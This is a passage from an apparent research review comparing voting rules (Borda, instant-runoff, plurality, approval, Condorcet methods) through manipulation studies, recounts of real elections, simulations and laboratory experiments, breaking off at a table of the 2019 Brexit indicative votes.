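Borda becomes more vulnerable to strategic voting as the number of options grows. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) measures the power of an insincere ballot in extra sincere votes. Under Borda with *m* options, that power is *m* − 2 votes, however many people vote. Someone who ranks A first and B second gives A a one-point lead over B, but ranking B last raises the lead to *m* − 1 points. With ten options, ranking B last therefore helps A against B as much as eight extra sincere ballots would.

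*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for groups. In its model, some share of the voters hold the same ranking and everyone else's ranking is random. Each rule has a threshold for that share. In large electorates, some group can almost always manipulate the result if the share is below the threshold, and almost never if it is above. With *m* candidates, the threshold is (*m* − 2)/(*m* + 1) for the Borda count, (*m* − 2)/(3*m* − 2) for plurality, and zero for instant-runoff.

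The table also includes minimax, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. Durand's study does not cover approval voting, and Chamberlin and colleagues assume in their approval figures that every voter approves two candidates.

| Rule | Fewest voters needed (Chamberlin and colleagues) | Elections no group could manipulate (Green-Armytage and colleagues) | Threshold with 3 options (Durand) | Threshold with 10 options (Durand) |
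|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff | 35 in one count, impossible in nine | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Minimax | 242 to 2,110 | 85% | 14% | 14% |
| Plurality | 1 to 778 | 77% | 14% | 29% |
| Approval voting | 32 to 662 | 72% | – | – |
| Borda count | 28 to 964 | 62% | 25% | 73% |

The model is very simple, but it predicted the order of most rules well when Durand tested it on Netflix ratings and American ranked-choice elections. In the Netflix data, groups could manipulate instant-runoff less than 12 percent of the time for every number of options from 3 to 11. Durand's earlier paper, *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025), reports that no group could manipulate instant-runoff in about 96 percent of profiles in both datasets. The trend for Borda is a problem for Emerson because his method is meant to put more options on the ballot.

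All these figures measure opportunities for manipulation and overstate how often it would succeed, because they assume that a group knows how everyone else will vote, acts together and meets no retaliation. Working out which ballots to cast is not much of an obstacle, however. *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (2010) describes two simple algorithms that found the best possible manipulation in many elections.

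Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, dropped the assumption of full knowledge. They trained over 100,000 neural networks, each to cast one vote in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received its own voter's preferences and one kind of information about the electorate, such as how many voters ranked each candidate first or who won each head-to-head contest. They then measured how much the voter gained, on average, compared with voting sincerely.

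The networks learned to manipulate the Borda count easily, even when given only the winner of each head-to-head contest. They gained much less under instant-runoff, although a voter with full information could have manipulated it quite profitably. Minimax and another Condorcet method, Split Cycle, were the most resistant to manipulation overall.

This is probably the most relevant evidence for committees, where one vote can matter and members often know something about their colleagues' views. With six candidates, knowing only how many first places each one had was almost useless for manipulating Borda, which suggests that a committee using Borda could partly protect itself by not holding a straw poll on every pair of options beforehand. However, the other voters in these tests were always sincere, and laboratory experiments and elections in Pacific island states have shown that real voters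 may not be.

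## Recounted ballots, simulations and polling-station trials: how often the rule matters

Theorists built most of the profiles in the earlier examples to make the rules disagree. Ordinary voters may rarely produce such profiles, so the examples do not show how often changing the voting rule would change the winner. A different winner seems to be uncommon in large public elections, unless the old rule was plurality, and is probably more common in small groups.

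Researchers use three methods to estimate how often the voting rule changes the winner. The first is to recount the rankings from a real election under other rules. These voters had a stake in the result, but they filled in their ballots with one particular rule in mind. The second is to simulate voters. A simulation can cover millions of elections, and each voter's preferences are known exactly, but the results depend on assumptions about where voters and candidates stand. The third is to ask voters leaving a polling station to fill in a second ballot. This can collect approvals or scores directly, but only from volunteers, whose answers don't affect the result.

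### Counting real rankings again

Song (2023), in *What difference does a voting rule make?*, compared pairs of rules on 1,022 profiles from the Politbarometer, a German opinion survey, and on 115 local American elections in which voters ranked the candidates. Plurality and approval voting disagreed most often, in 24.41 percent of cases. Minimax and STAR disagreed least, in 0.39 percent. (Under STAR, voters score the options, and the two with the highest totals go to a runoff, which the one that more voters scored higher wins.)

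All 115 elections and all but one of the surveys had a Condorcet winner, which helps to explain the low figure. Minimax always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, so it can differ from STAR only when STAR elects someone else, or in the one survey that had no Condorcet winner. STAR therefore failed to elect the Condorcet winner in at most about one case in 250.

McCune and McCune also concluded, in a study of American single-winner elections, that the choice between methods rarely matters once plurality is excluded (cited in Darmann and Klamler, 2023, *Does the rule matter?*).

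Michel Regenwetter and colleagues found an early version of this result in 2007, when they recounted the American Psychological Association presidential elections that the previous section used to measure manipulation. They called the agreement between rules "unexpected" in their title. Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, report that a later study of the association's elections, which Regenwetter co-wrote, also found Condorcet winners in nearly all cases. Elections without one made up 6.7 percent of one dataset and less than 0.3 percent of every other. When there was a Condorcet winner, the rules tested in that study elected that candidate at least 95 percent of the time.

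Boehmer and Schaar doubted that this agreement would hold outside political elections, which usually have few candidates and many voters. They collected rankings from sports, music charts and quality-of-life statistics. In a Formula 1 race, for example, the drivers are the options and each lap counts as a voter, with the drivers ranked by their times on that lap. They drew 500 elections from each of 12 datasets, with 15 options and 30 voters per election.

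Borda and plurality elected the same option in 74 percent of these elections, the lowest agreement between any two of the five rules compared. Instant-runoff and two-round voting agreed most often, in 96 percent. Agreement was much lower in elections without a Condorcet winner. Instant-runoff and two-round voting still agreed in 82 percent of those, but agreement between every other pair fell by 27 to 48 percentage points, so Borda and plurality agreed in fewer than half.

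When there was a Condorcet winner, instant-runoff elected it 94 percent of the time, and plurality and Borda each did so 88 percent of the time. Boehmer and Schaar were surprised that plurality and Borda tied, because Borda uses much more of each ballot. But plurality can fail to elect a Condorcet winner because similar options split the first-place votes, as in the 40-35-25 example, while Borda can fail to elect one because another option has broader support, as in the 51-49 example. Someone who wants the option with the broadest support to win would consider the first result an error and the second a success, so a low rate of electing Condorcet winners is not always a fault.

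Rules that agree on the winner can also rank the other options differently. For most pairs of rules, the average correlation between their full rankings was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. A committee that votes to draw up a shortlist could therefore get a different shortlist under a different rule, even if the same option came first.

### Why small polls often have no Condorcet winner

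If rules agree mainly when there is a Condorcet winner, how often the choice of rule matters depends on how common Condorcet winners are. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) looked for them in online polls from a free ranked-voting website and in public elections in three countries. Their American data also include 28 elections for officers of the American Psychological Association, all of which had a Condorcet winner. The table adds Boehmer and Schaar's small elections for comparison.

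| Source of the rankings | Elections | Average number of options | Average number of voters | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 73.62% |
| Sports, charts and statistics | 6,000 | 15 | 30 | 86% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 98.69% |
| American ranked elections | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 99.63% |
| Australian elections | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 100% |

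(The averages for the online polls cover only those with a Condorcet winner.)

Part of the difference is due to ties. A Condorcet winner has to beat every rival outright, and small groups often split evenly. If 30 voters chose between two options by tossing coins, they would tie about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 0.3 percent for 70,000 voters. Boehmer and Schaar's results suggest that this effect is large. Of their elections, 14 percent had no Condorcet winner. In more than half of those, or 8 percent of all elections, some option lost no head-to-head contest but tied at least one.

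The number of options matters too, since a Condorcet winner has to win eight contests when there are nine options but only four when there are five. Yet Boehmer and Schaar's elections had a Condorcet winner more often than the online polls did, even though they had more options and about as many voters. Many of their rankings are very similar, such as the weekly rankings of the same boxers over a year. In the datasets with the most similar rankings, about 96 percent of the elections had a Condorcet winner. When the "voters" were separate measures of the quality of life in cities, which wouldn't be expected to rank the cities similarly, only 37 percent did.

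In public elections, parties and campaigns probably make voters' rankings more alike by giving voters a shared picture of who stands where. Majorities cannot form a cycle if all the rankings fit a single line and the number of voters is odd (section on consensus). Friends choosing a film or colleagues choosing a meeting date may share no such line.

This limits how far the reassuring figures from public elections apply to Emerson's proposals. He wants preferential voting in parliaments and in community groups like the one that had to paint its door. A group of eleven people is much more like an online poll than an American mayoral election, so the choice of rule is likely to matter more often there.

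### Burlington 2009 and other real splits

Different voting rules sometimes pick different winners in large real elections, as they do in theorists' invented examples. In March 2009, Burlington, Vermont, used instant-runoff voting to choose its mayor from five candidates. Bob Kiss, the Progressive incumbent, won. Kurt Wright, a Republican, had the most first-choice votes and would have won under plurality, while Andy Montroll, a Democrat, was the Condorcet winner.

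The 40-35-25 example has the same pattern, with Wright as A, Kiss as B and Montroll as C. A Condorcet winner who reaches the final round of an instant runoff always wins it, so Montroll must have been eliminated earlier, for lack of first-place votes.

In Alaska's special election for the US House of Representatives in August 2022, Mary Peltola, a Democrat, had the most first-choice votes and also won under instant-runoff. But Nick Begich, a Republican, would have beaten both Peltola and the other Republican, Sarah Palin, in head-to-head contests. He was eliminated first because he had the fewest first-choice votes of the three.

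Two of the American elections had no Condorcet winner. One was for a Minneapolis council seat in 2021, and the other was for an Oakland school board seat in November 2022. In head-to-head comparisons in Oakland, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson won under instant-runoff after officials corrected a counting error that had first made Resnick the winner.

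These cases show that the choice of voting rule can decide who holds public office. But they are famous partly because they are unusual, so they are a poor guide to how often the rule matters.

### Does instant-runoff elect unpopular candidates?

Instant-runoff can never elect a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest, at least when there are no ties. But it can elect the candidate with the lowest Borda score. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, give an example with 19 voters:

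- 6 rank A, B, C
- 8 rank B, C, A
- 4 rank C, A, B
- 1 ranks C, B, A

C has only five first places and drops out. Four of its ballots pass to A, which then beats B 10–9. However, A has the lowest Borda score, with 16 points against 23 for B and 18 for C.

McCune and Wilson calculated the exact or approximate probability of this happening under two purely random models. They also simulated elections in which voters and candidates have positions on a line or a plane, and each voter ranks three candidates from nearest to farthest. They ran 100,000 elections for each spatial model, with 4,001 voters in each election.

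| Model, with every voter ranking all three candidates | Elections in which instant-runoff elects the lowest Borda scorer |
|---|---|
| Each voter picks a ranking at random | 2.81% |
| Every possible profile is equally likely | 1.78% |
| One cluster of voters on a line | 1.74% |
| Two clusters on a line, of equal size | 8.86% |
| Two clusters on a line, split 60–40 | 1.68% |
| A plane, with voters split into two equal clusters in each direction | 12.08% |

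The figure is highest in electorates that divide evenly into camps. Typically, two candidates stand on one side of the divide and one on the other. The two split their side's support, so the more central of them has the fewest first preferences despite being the Condorcet winner. When that candidate is eliminated, most of their ballots pass to the other candidate on the same side, who narrowly wins. The authors call this a "center squeeze".

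Real ballots gave lower figures than the polarised models. McCune and Wilson ran instant-runoff on each election until three candidates remained. If a ballot ranked only one of the three, they filled in the rest to match the fuller ballots with the same first choice. Instant-runoff elected the candidate with the lowest Borda score in 1 of 401 American elections, 1 of 325 Australian ones and 17 of 1,128 Scottish ones. The Scottish elections are a weaker test because most filled several seats at once and parties often ran more than one candidate.

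In some sharply divided electorates, plurality did better than instant-runoff on this test, electing the lowest Borda scorer less often. This is because a candidate with no rival in their camp gets so many first places that their Borda score is rarely the lowest. But plurality was much more likely to elect the candidate who was farthest from the voters on average.

The choice of measure has an even larger effect when some voters rank only one candidate. In the model with the highest figure, McCune and Wilson gave each voter a 35 percent chance of doing so, which is typical of American elections with three candidates. If unranked candidates split the remaining points, the share of elections in which instant-runoff chose the lowest Borda scorer fell from 12.08 percent to 0.3 percent, but the share in which it chose the candidate farthest from the voters rose from 2.70 percent to 21.2 percent.

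### Which rule elects candidates near the middle?

Other simulations measure how far the winner is from the median voter, who has half the electorate on either side. McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, used the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 50,000 Americans. Respondents placed themselves on a seven-step scale from very liberal to very conservative. The researchers turned each state's answers into 100,001 simulated voters on a line of length 1. In a more polarised version, they moved people who chose the middle of the scale towards the party they leaned to.

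They then picked four voters at random to be the candidates and repeated this 100,000 times for every state and the District of Columbia. In the simplest model, everyone votes, knows exactly where the candidates stand and ranks all four. A more realistic one adds three complications:

- Voters leave out candidates who are too far away from them.
- Voters stay at home if no candidate is close.
- Voters misjudge the candidates' positions by a random amount.

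The table shows the winner's average distance from the median voter in the polarised version. Bucklin voting works like Sertel's majoritarian compromise.

| Rule | Everyone ranks all four candidates | Voters leave out distant candidates | All three complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.203 |
| Instant-runoff | 0.142 | 0.148 | 0.183 |
| Borda count | 0.122 | 0.157 | 0.166 |
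| Bucklin voting | 0.105 | 0.137 | 0.163 |
| Condorcet (minimax if there is no Condorcet winner) | 0.101 | 0.144 | 0.173 |

Condorcet's lead in the first column follows from the set-up, because on a line the Condorcet winner is the median voter's favourite and no rule could choose a candidate closer to the middle. The simulation shows how large the gaps are. The instant-runoff winner was about 41 percent farther from the middle than the Condorcet winner, and the plurality winner was almost twice as far.

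Most of this advantage disappears when voters leave out distant candidates. A voter at one end of the line may rank only the nearest candidate, and that ballot no longer helps a centrist beat someone at the other end. With all three complications, the instant-runoff winner was only about 6 percent farther from the middle than the Condorcet winner. Either Borda or Bucklin came closest to the median voter in every state except Vermont, where instant-runoff did.

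This gives some support, though not very stable support, for the Borda count as a way to find moderate winners. Borda did worse than instant-runoff when short ballots were the only complication, but clearly better, by 0.127 to 0.152, when the researchers instead chose at random which voters would cast short ballots. Its performance therefore depends on why voters leave candidates off their ballots, and McCune and colleagues say they know of no thorough study of that.

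They also gave full points to a first preference when the voter ranked no other option, which Emerson's modified Borda count does not do, so the figures do not show how his rule would perform.

Two rules can also disagree often even when their winners are, on average, equally moderate. In one version of the Michigan simulation, with four candidates and a less polarised electorate, instant-runoff and Condorcet winners were about equally far from the middle, but the rules chose different winners in about 35 percent of the elections because instant-runoff favoured moderates on the left and Condorcet favoured moderates on the right. Such disagreements are probably less common in practice, because the simulated candidates were random and real elections seldom have four candidates with a serious chance.

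A winner near the median voter is not necessarily a consensus choice either, as the 51-49 example showed.

### Asking people who have just voted

Researchers using recounts or simulations have to guess how voters would fill in an approval or scoring ballot, but in a trial on election day they can ask them. Baujard and colleagues have studied French elections this way, and Alós-Ferrer and Granić have studied German ones.

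Darmann and Klamler surveyed 937 people outside nine polling stations in the Austrian city of Graz during the regional election of November 2019. Respondents reported which party they had voted for, ranked all six parties, rated them on several scales and marked the ones they approved of. The questionnaire did not mention voting rules, so the researchers assume that the answers were sincere.

The Greens came first under eight of the nine rules tested, but the order below first place changed more. NEOS, a centrist party that many people found acceptable but few felt strongly about, did better under rules that used more information about voters' preferences. The right-wing Freedom Party and the conservative People's Party, which divided opinion more sharply, tended to do worse under those rules. Changes below first place matter more in a parliamentary election than in a presidential one, because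 parties win seats in proportion to their votes. A similar survey at the region's 2015 election also found a consistent winner, the Social Democrats.

The exception in 2019 was the rule that elects the option with the fewest last places. It elected the People's Party because many of the party's opponents disliked the Freedom Party even more. This rule elected the compromise in both of our standard examples, but here it elected a party that the researchers describe as polarising.

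In the official count at these nine polling stations, the People's Party beat the Greens by 23.9 percent to 21.7 percent. But the Greens came first when the researchers counted the sincere first choices people gave in the survey. Darmann and Klamler conclude that a significant share of voters had voted strategically. By contrast, most changes of voting rule did not change the leading party in Graz.

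However, the sample was far from representative. Of the participants, 36 percent said they had voted Green, compared with 22 percent in the official results, and only 6 percent said they had voted for the Freedom Party, compared with 15 percent. To correct this, the researchers counted each Freedom Party voter as 2.48 people and each Green voter as 0.60. The results for Freedom Party voters therefore rest on the answers of about 55 people. If those who answered had milder views than those who walked past, the results would misrepresent how the party's supporters ranked the others.

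Telephone and panel surveys can reach more people than a team outside a polling station. Barbaro, Kurella and Roth (2024), in *Electoral outcomes versus voters' preferences*, used 33,264 responses to German polls from 2021. Respondents ranked their three favourite parties and rated each party from −5 to +5, and the researchers used the ratings to rank the rest. They found that rules based on first choices and rules based on whole rankings gave significantly different results.

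They also found that, over time, parties can gain seats while their general popularity falls. In their invented example, a party starts as every voter's second choice and wins no votes, although it would beat each rival head to head. It then adopts a programme that makes it the favourite of 34 percent and the last choice of everyone else. Under plurality it now comes first, because its three rivals have 33.5 percent, 32.5 percent and nothing. Recounting a single election cannot reveal this effect of the rule, which appears only when parties change what they offer.

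### Would people have cast the same ballots?

The largest figure in Song's comparison, the 24.41 percent for plurality and approval, is one of the hardest to apply to real elections. Rankings do not show which options a voter approves of, and ratings show this only if someone chooses a cut-off. One respondent in the German polls gave the six parties 5, 3, 1, 0, −2 and −5. She approves three parties if approval means a rating above zero, four if zero is enough, and two if it requires at least 3. How often approval voting disagrees with another rule therefore depends partly on the cut-off chosen.

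Rankings raise a similar problem, because voters have little reason to think hard about preferences that will not count. Palin reached the final round in Alaska, so the instant-runoff count never used her supporters' second choices, but Begich's status as Condorcet winner depends on them. Palin had urged her supporters to rank nobody else, and 36 percent did. McCune and colleagues calculate that if about 8,500 more had followed her advice, Peltola would have been the Condorcet winner. Under a Condorcet rule, Palin's and Peltola's campaigns would both have had a reason to ask their supporters to rank fewer candidates or to rank Begich last.

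The voting rule may also affect who stands. A centrist who expects to be eliminated early under instant-runoff may not run. A party may nominate only one candidate under plurality to avoid splitting its vote, but might nominate several under the Borda count. Recounts leave out any candidates the existing rule deterred, so they may understate how much a different rule would eventually change who wins.

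## Laboratory experiments: which rules select the compromise

Recounts and simulations do not show how people would have voted under a different rule. In a laboratory, researchers can have the same people vote under several rules. They can also pay participants according to which option wins, so the researchers know how much each person gains from each result.

Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2022), in *Voting for Compromises*, used this method to find out which rules elect a compromise when one is on the ballot. Their working paper, dating from 2021 and revised in April 2022, reports three experiments with 5,820 participants in total.

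### Three camps and a compromise

Each electorate had three camps. Before voting, participants saw what every camp would earn from every option. Three options each favoured one camp. The ballot also included an equal split, an "efficient" option with a higher total payoff, or both. The researchers called the four combinations societies 1 to 4.

| Option | Camp 1 | Camp 2 | Camp 3 | Average with equal camps | On the ballot in |
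|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp 1's option | 95 | 55 | 45 | 65 | All societies |
| Camp 2's option | 45 | 95 | 55 | 65 | All societies |
| Camp 3's option | 55 | 45 | 95 | 65 | All societies |
| Equal split | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | Societies 1, 3 and 4 |
| Efficient option | 90 | 80 | 40 | 70 | Societies 2 and 3 |
| Efficient option (society 4 version) | 62 | 58 | 90 | 70 | Society 4 |

If voters care only about money, everyone in society 1 ranks the equal split second. It beats each camp's option by two to one, so it is the Condorcet winner even though nobody ranks it first. The efficient option is more divisive. In societies 2 and 3, camps 1 and 2 rank it second and camp 3 ranks it last. In society 4, it mainly benefits camp 3, and the other two camps prefer the equal split.

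The laboratory experiment in Cologne divided 180 people into 30 electorates of six, each with two members from each camp. A unit was worth 20 euro cents, so a member of camp 1 would earn €19 if camp 1's option won and €13 from the equal split. Everyone voted under plurality, approval and Borda. Nobody learned any results until the end, when the researchers drew one election at random and paid everyone according to its winner.

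### What each rule elected

The table shows how often a compromise won. A tie for first place counts as a fraction of a win.

| Society | Plurality | Approval | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: equal split | 38.9% | 74.2% | 96.7% |
| 2: efficient option | 33.1% | 55.0% | 38.3% |
| 3: either compromise | 45.7% | 81.1% | 90.7% |
| 4: either compromise under plurality, equal split alone under the others | 29.6% | 57.8% | 72.8% |

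In society 1, small differences in support produced these large differences in winners. The equal split received 28.3 percent of the votes under plurality and 35.4 percent of the points under Borda. With six voters, that plurality share was an average of 1.7 votes, compared with 1.4 for each camp's option, so one voter could easily change the result. Under Borda, the equal split averaged 12.7 of the 36 points, compared with 7.8 for each camp's option, a much safer lead. The two percentages also measure different things, because a voter who sincerely ranks the equal split second gives it a third of their points under Borda but nothing under plurality.

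Even under plurality, the equal split won more often than any other single option in society 1, though the camps' own options together won most of the elections.

In society 2, approval elected the efficient option significantly more often than plurality did, but Borda did not. This is weak evidence against Borda because, judging by the payoffs, the efficient option is last for a third of the voters, loses head to head to the options of camps 1 and 2, and ties for the lowest Borda score. It counts as a compromise here only because it raises the total payoff.

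In society 3, which offered both compromises, approval elected the efficient option in 58.2 percent of elections, while Borda elected the equal split in 64.8 percent. The payoffs do not determine which is better, because two-thirds of the voters prefer the efficient option to the equal split, but it costs camp 3 more than a third of its earnings. In society 4, where the efficient option benefits only a minority, both rules usually elected the equal split. The usual winner under approval therefore depended on how many people the efficient option helped, while Borda usually elected the equal split in both societies.

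### More voters and unequal camps

Two online experiments with British participants repeated societies 3 and 4 with lower stakes. One had two electorates of 1,200 voters. In both, plurality elected camp 3's option and Borda elected the equal split. Approval elected the efficient option in society 3 and the equal split in society 4, as it usually had in the laboratory.

Plurality failed in these electorates partly because two compromises on the ballot divided the votes for compromise. In society 3, the equal split got 196 votes and the efficient option 188, for a total of 384. The three camps' own options shared 816 votes and each got at least 263, so none can have had more than 290. The two compromises therefore had enough votes between them to win, though not all of those voters would have agreed on one compromise.

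The other online experiment used electorates of 30 and tested whether the results depend on the camps being equal in size. With equal camps and sincere voting, plurality produces a three-way tie, which a few stray votes can break in favour of any option. The experiment therefore compared electorates split 10, 10 and 10 with electorates split 8, 9 and 13.

Unequal camps made plurality less likely to elect a compromise. In society 3, the camps' own options won 66.0 percent of plurality elections when the camps were equal and 92.6 percent when they were not, so near-ties between the camps had evidently been helping the compromises. Unequal camps also made compromises less likely to win under approval and Borda, but the camps' own options still won far fewer elections than under plurality. Their share rose from 1.9 to 24.1 percent under approval and from 2.8 to 17.6 percent under Borda.

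### Instant-runoff and two-round voting

Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier estimated the instant-runoff results from rankings that participants gave in a separate task, since nobody in these experiments voted under that rule. In the ranking task, the computer would pick one participant and implement that person's first choice. There was a small chance that the first choice would be unavailable, in which case the second would be used, and so on. This gave participants a reason to rank every option honestly.

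In the electorates of six, instant-runoff elected the equal split in 12 percent of cases in society 1 and 5 percent in society 4. It elected the efficient option in 8 percent of cases in society 2 and each compromise in 3 percent in society 3. Two-round voting gave identical results. Few people rank a compromise first, so it is eliminated early, as C is in the 40-35-25 example.

This comparison disadvantages instant-runoff because it assumes sincere rankings but uses plurality votes that were often strategic. That assumption may still be reasonable. *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules* (Van der Straeten et al., 2010) found that participants voted sincerely under the single transferable vote, apparently because working out a better strategy was too hard. In two-round elections they used simple rules of thumb, so the estimates for that system are less reliable.

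Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier also write that compromises did worse under instant-runoff than under plurality when the camps were unequal, but their figures show the opposite. With unequal camps, a compromise won 25 percent of the instant-runoff counts and 7.4 percent of the plurality elections in society 3, and 33 and 11.4 percent in society 4. In their figures, compromises did worse under instant-runoff only when the camps were equal.

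### Strategic votes that helped the compromise

The private rankings also show how often people voted insincerely. In Cologne, only 11 to 13 percent of participants ever ranked the equal split above their own camp's option, yet the equal split received 28.3 percent of the plurality votes in society 1. More than half of those votes must have come from people who privately preferred their own camp's option and presumably chose the equal split because they feared another camp would win.

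The same reasoning can also take votes away from a compromise that seems to have no chance of winning. In society 3, the voters who gained from the efficient option gave it 37.5 percent of their plurality votes. In society 4, where such voters were a minority, they gave it only 20.0 percent. Their support for it under approval and Borda hardly differed between the two societies.

Insincere ballots were common under plurality and Borda, and much rarer under approval. But sincerity is a stricter test for some rules than for others, because a four-option ballot filled in at random would be sincere about one time in four under plurality or approval, and one time in 24 under Borda.

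Overall, compromises won more often than they would have if everyone had voted sincerely according to the payoffs. Burying did little damage under Borda, perhaps partly because participants never saw how the others had voted. Kube and Puppe, in *(When and How) Do Voters Try to Manipulate?*, found surprisingly little manipulation in Borda elections, even among people who knew the other voters' preferences. Manipulation rose significantly when they also knew how the others had voted.

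### A measure of legitimacy that needs no opinions

An appendix to *Voting for Compromises* compares winners by "legitimacy", the share of the maximum possible votes, approvals or points that each received. For Borda, this measure is close to Emerson's consensus coefficient. In the electorates of six, the most frequent winners averaged 40.1 percent under plurality, 68.0 percent under approval and 66.8 percent under Borda. In the electorates of 1,200, the figures were 24.4, 59.1 and 59.1 percent.

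Most of the gap comes from how the two ballots are scored. With five options, the average option gets 20 percent of the possible votes under plurality and 50 percent of the possible points under Borda. Participants were not asked whether they accepted the winner, so these figures are not evidence that losers would accept a Borda result more readily.

### When voters can learn from earlier elections

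In these experiments, the ballot included a compromise, and every voter was told what it was worth to each camp. If people vote sincerely, Borda elects the equal split in every society that offers it. The experiments therefore test whether real voters prevent that result by voting insincerely. They do not test how often a compromise exists or how easily voters recognise one.

Granić (2016), in *The Problem of the Divided Majority*, removed some of that help. In Konstanz, 336 participants voted in electorates of seven:

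- 2 voters rank A, D, C, B
- 3 voters rank B, D, C, A
- 2 voters rank C, D, A, B

A voter's favourite paid 100 units and D paid everyone 80. D is the Condorcet winner and the sincere Borda winner, but sincere plurality voting elects B, the last choice of four of the seven voters. Each electorate voted eight times in a row and saw the result each time. Half the participants knew everyone's payoffs, and the rest knew only their own.

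| How often D won | Plurality | Approval | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters knew everyone's payoffs | 54% | 75% | 73% |
| Voters knew only their own payoffs | 9% | 62% | 72% |

Participants who knew everyone's payoffs learned to elect D under plurality. After two practice series with other electorates, D won 75 percent of the final elections under plurality, 79 percent under approval and 85 percent under Borda, and the differences were no longer significant. When participants didn't know everyone's payoffs, D still won only 38 percent of the final elections under plurality. These participants learned to defeat B, but often by uniting behind A or C. D was nobody's favourite and got few votes at the start, so they couldn't tell from the early results that everyone liked it.

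Plurality may therefore work well for a small committee whose members know one another's views and vote together often. Granić also suggests using approval or Borda ballots in opinion polls, which could reveal a popular compromise to voters without changing the voting rule.

Seeing the results gave participants more chance to vote strategically, and fewer than half the Borda ballots were sincere. By Granić's figures, about 13 percent of all Borda ballots insincerely ranked D last to help the voter's favourite, while about 21 percent raised D to first place to stop something worse. D still won nearly three-quarters of the elections.

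### Where other experiments disagree

Earlier experiments instead tested whether a divided majority can defeat an option it dislikes. According to Granić, they typically offered this majority two equally attractive options and no separate compromise. In *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections* (1993), by Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues, opinion polls significantly reduced how often the disliked candidate won under plurality. The majority usually united behind whichever of its candidates was listed first on the ballot, so the coordination was effective but provides little evidence of that candidate's merits.

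The same team then compared plurality, approval and Borda in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues, 1996), using an example of Borda's. A candidate who would lose every head-to-head contest sometimes won under each rule, with or without polls. Plurality tended to reduce the race to two candidates, while approval and Borda often produced close three-way races. These results are less favourable to approval and Borda than the later ones, perhaps because no option was everyone's second choice.

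Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, found that people voted sincerely most often under plurality and least often under Borda. Plurality voters were also the most likely to choose the ballot that served them best. According to *Evaluating the Properties of a First Choice Weighted Approval Voting System* (2020), her experiment with New York University students suggests that plurality is harder to manipulate than approval and gives participants a higher total payoff.

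That conflicts with *Divided Majority and Information Aggregation*, in which Castanheira De Moura, Bouton and Llorente-Saguer found that approval voting brought participants substantial gains over plurality. Their voters were uncertain about the electorate as a whole, the condition under which Granić also found that plurality performed worst. Differences in how much voters knew about one another probably explain some of the disagreement, and differences in payoffs, which each team designed for itself, may explain more of it.

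A more recent experiment shows that plurality results can depend on what voters are called. In *The framing of elections*, Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and García-Segarra (2025) had 144 people in Spain vote in electorates of six. The instructions and voting screens called half of them "cooperators" and the other half "competitors". In one set of elections, where the equal split was everyone's second choice, it won under plurality 80.6 percent of the time among cooperators and 55.6 percent among competitors. In another set, where the efficient option benefited a majority, the equal split won 19.4 percent of the time among cooperators and 5.6 percent among competitors. The labels made no significant difference under approval. The experiment did not test Borda.

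The payoffs may partly explain why plurality elected the equal split much more often here than in society 1 in Cologne. Voters gave up 20 or 30 units by accepting the equal split instead of their favourite, compared with 30 in Cologne, and they could lose more if another camp won. A compromise seems able to win under plurality when voters fear the alternatives enough.

### When one camp has a majority

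No camp had a majority in these experiments. The largest camp in any of Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier's electorates had 13 of the 30 voters, Granić's largest had three of seven, and each camp in the 2025 experiment had two of six. So the experiments resemble the 40-35-25 example, not the 51-49 example, where electing the compromise means overruling a majority.

Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier think any voting rule is unlikely to produce a compromise when a majority camp's interests are directly opposed to everyone else's. This seems too pessimistic for sincere voters, given the payoffs they used. Suppose camp 1 in society 1 has 16 of 30 voters and the other two camps have seven each. Plurality and instant-runoff elect camp 1's option. The equal split wins under Borda by 60 points to 55, and would keep winning until camp 1 had 60 percent of the voters. It also wins under approval if everyone approves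 their top two options.

But the majority could easily prevent this, as in the 51-49 example. Under Borda, only three of camp 1's 16 members would have to bury the equal split, while under approval all but one would have to approve only their own option. Burying D was less common in Granić's experiment than the three in 16 needed here, but his voters were not part of a majority, and a camp that can get its first choice has less reason to settle for its second.

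People may also be reluctant to choose rules that restrain a majority, even when a minority has more at stake. In the experiment in *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, participants chose voting rules for decisions between two options. They gave the minority more protection when it had more to lose, but still too little, which substantially reduced the total payoff.

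## Cases: public bodies that voted on more than two options

Real votes can show how a rule works when the stakes are high, but they rarely show which option would have won under a different rule, because hardly anyone in politics collects full rankings. People also often fight over which options to list, whereas researchers running an experiment choose the options themselves and know what each result is worth to every voter.

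### Eight yes/no votes on Brexit

In the UK's 2016 referendum, 52 percent of voters rejected membership of the European Union. Emerson argues in *Decision-making* that this was a yes/no vote on one of four options. The other three were to join the European Economic Area, which shares the EU's single market; to form a customs union with the EU; or to trade on World Trade Organization terms. The result did not show which of these the 52 percent wanted.

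By late March 2019 the House of Commons had twice rejected the government's withdrawal agreement, but it had also voted against leaving without one. MPs took control of the timetable to hold "indicative" votes, which test opinion without binding the government. They submitted motions for 16 approaches, and the Speaker selected eight. On 27 March MPs could vote aye or no on each. UK Parliament's *What's next for Brexit?* (2019) gives the results:

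| Option | Ayes | Noes | Lost by |
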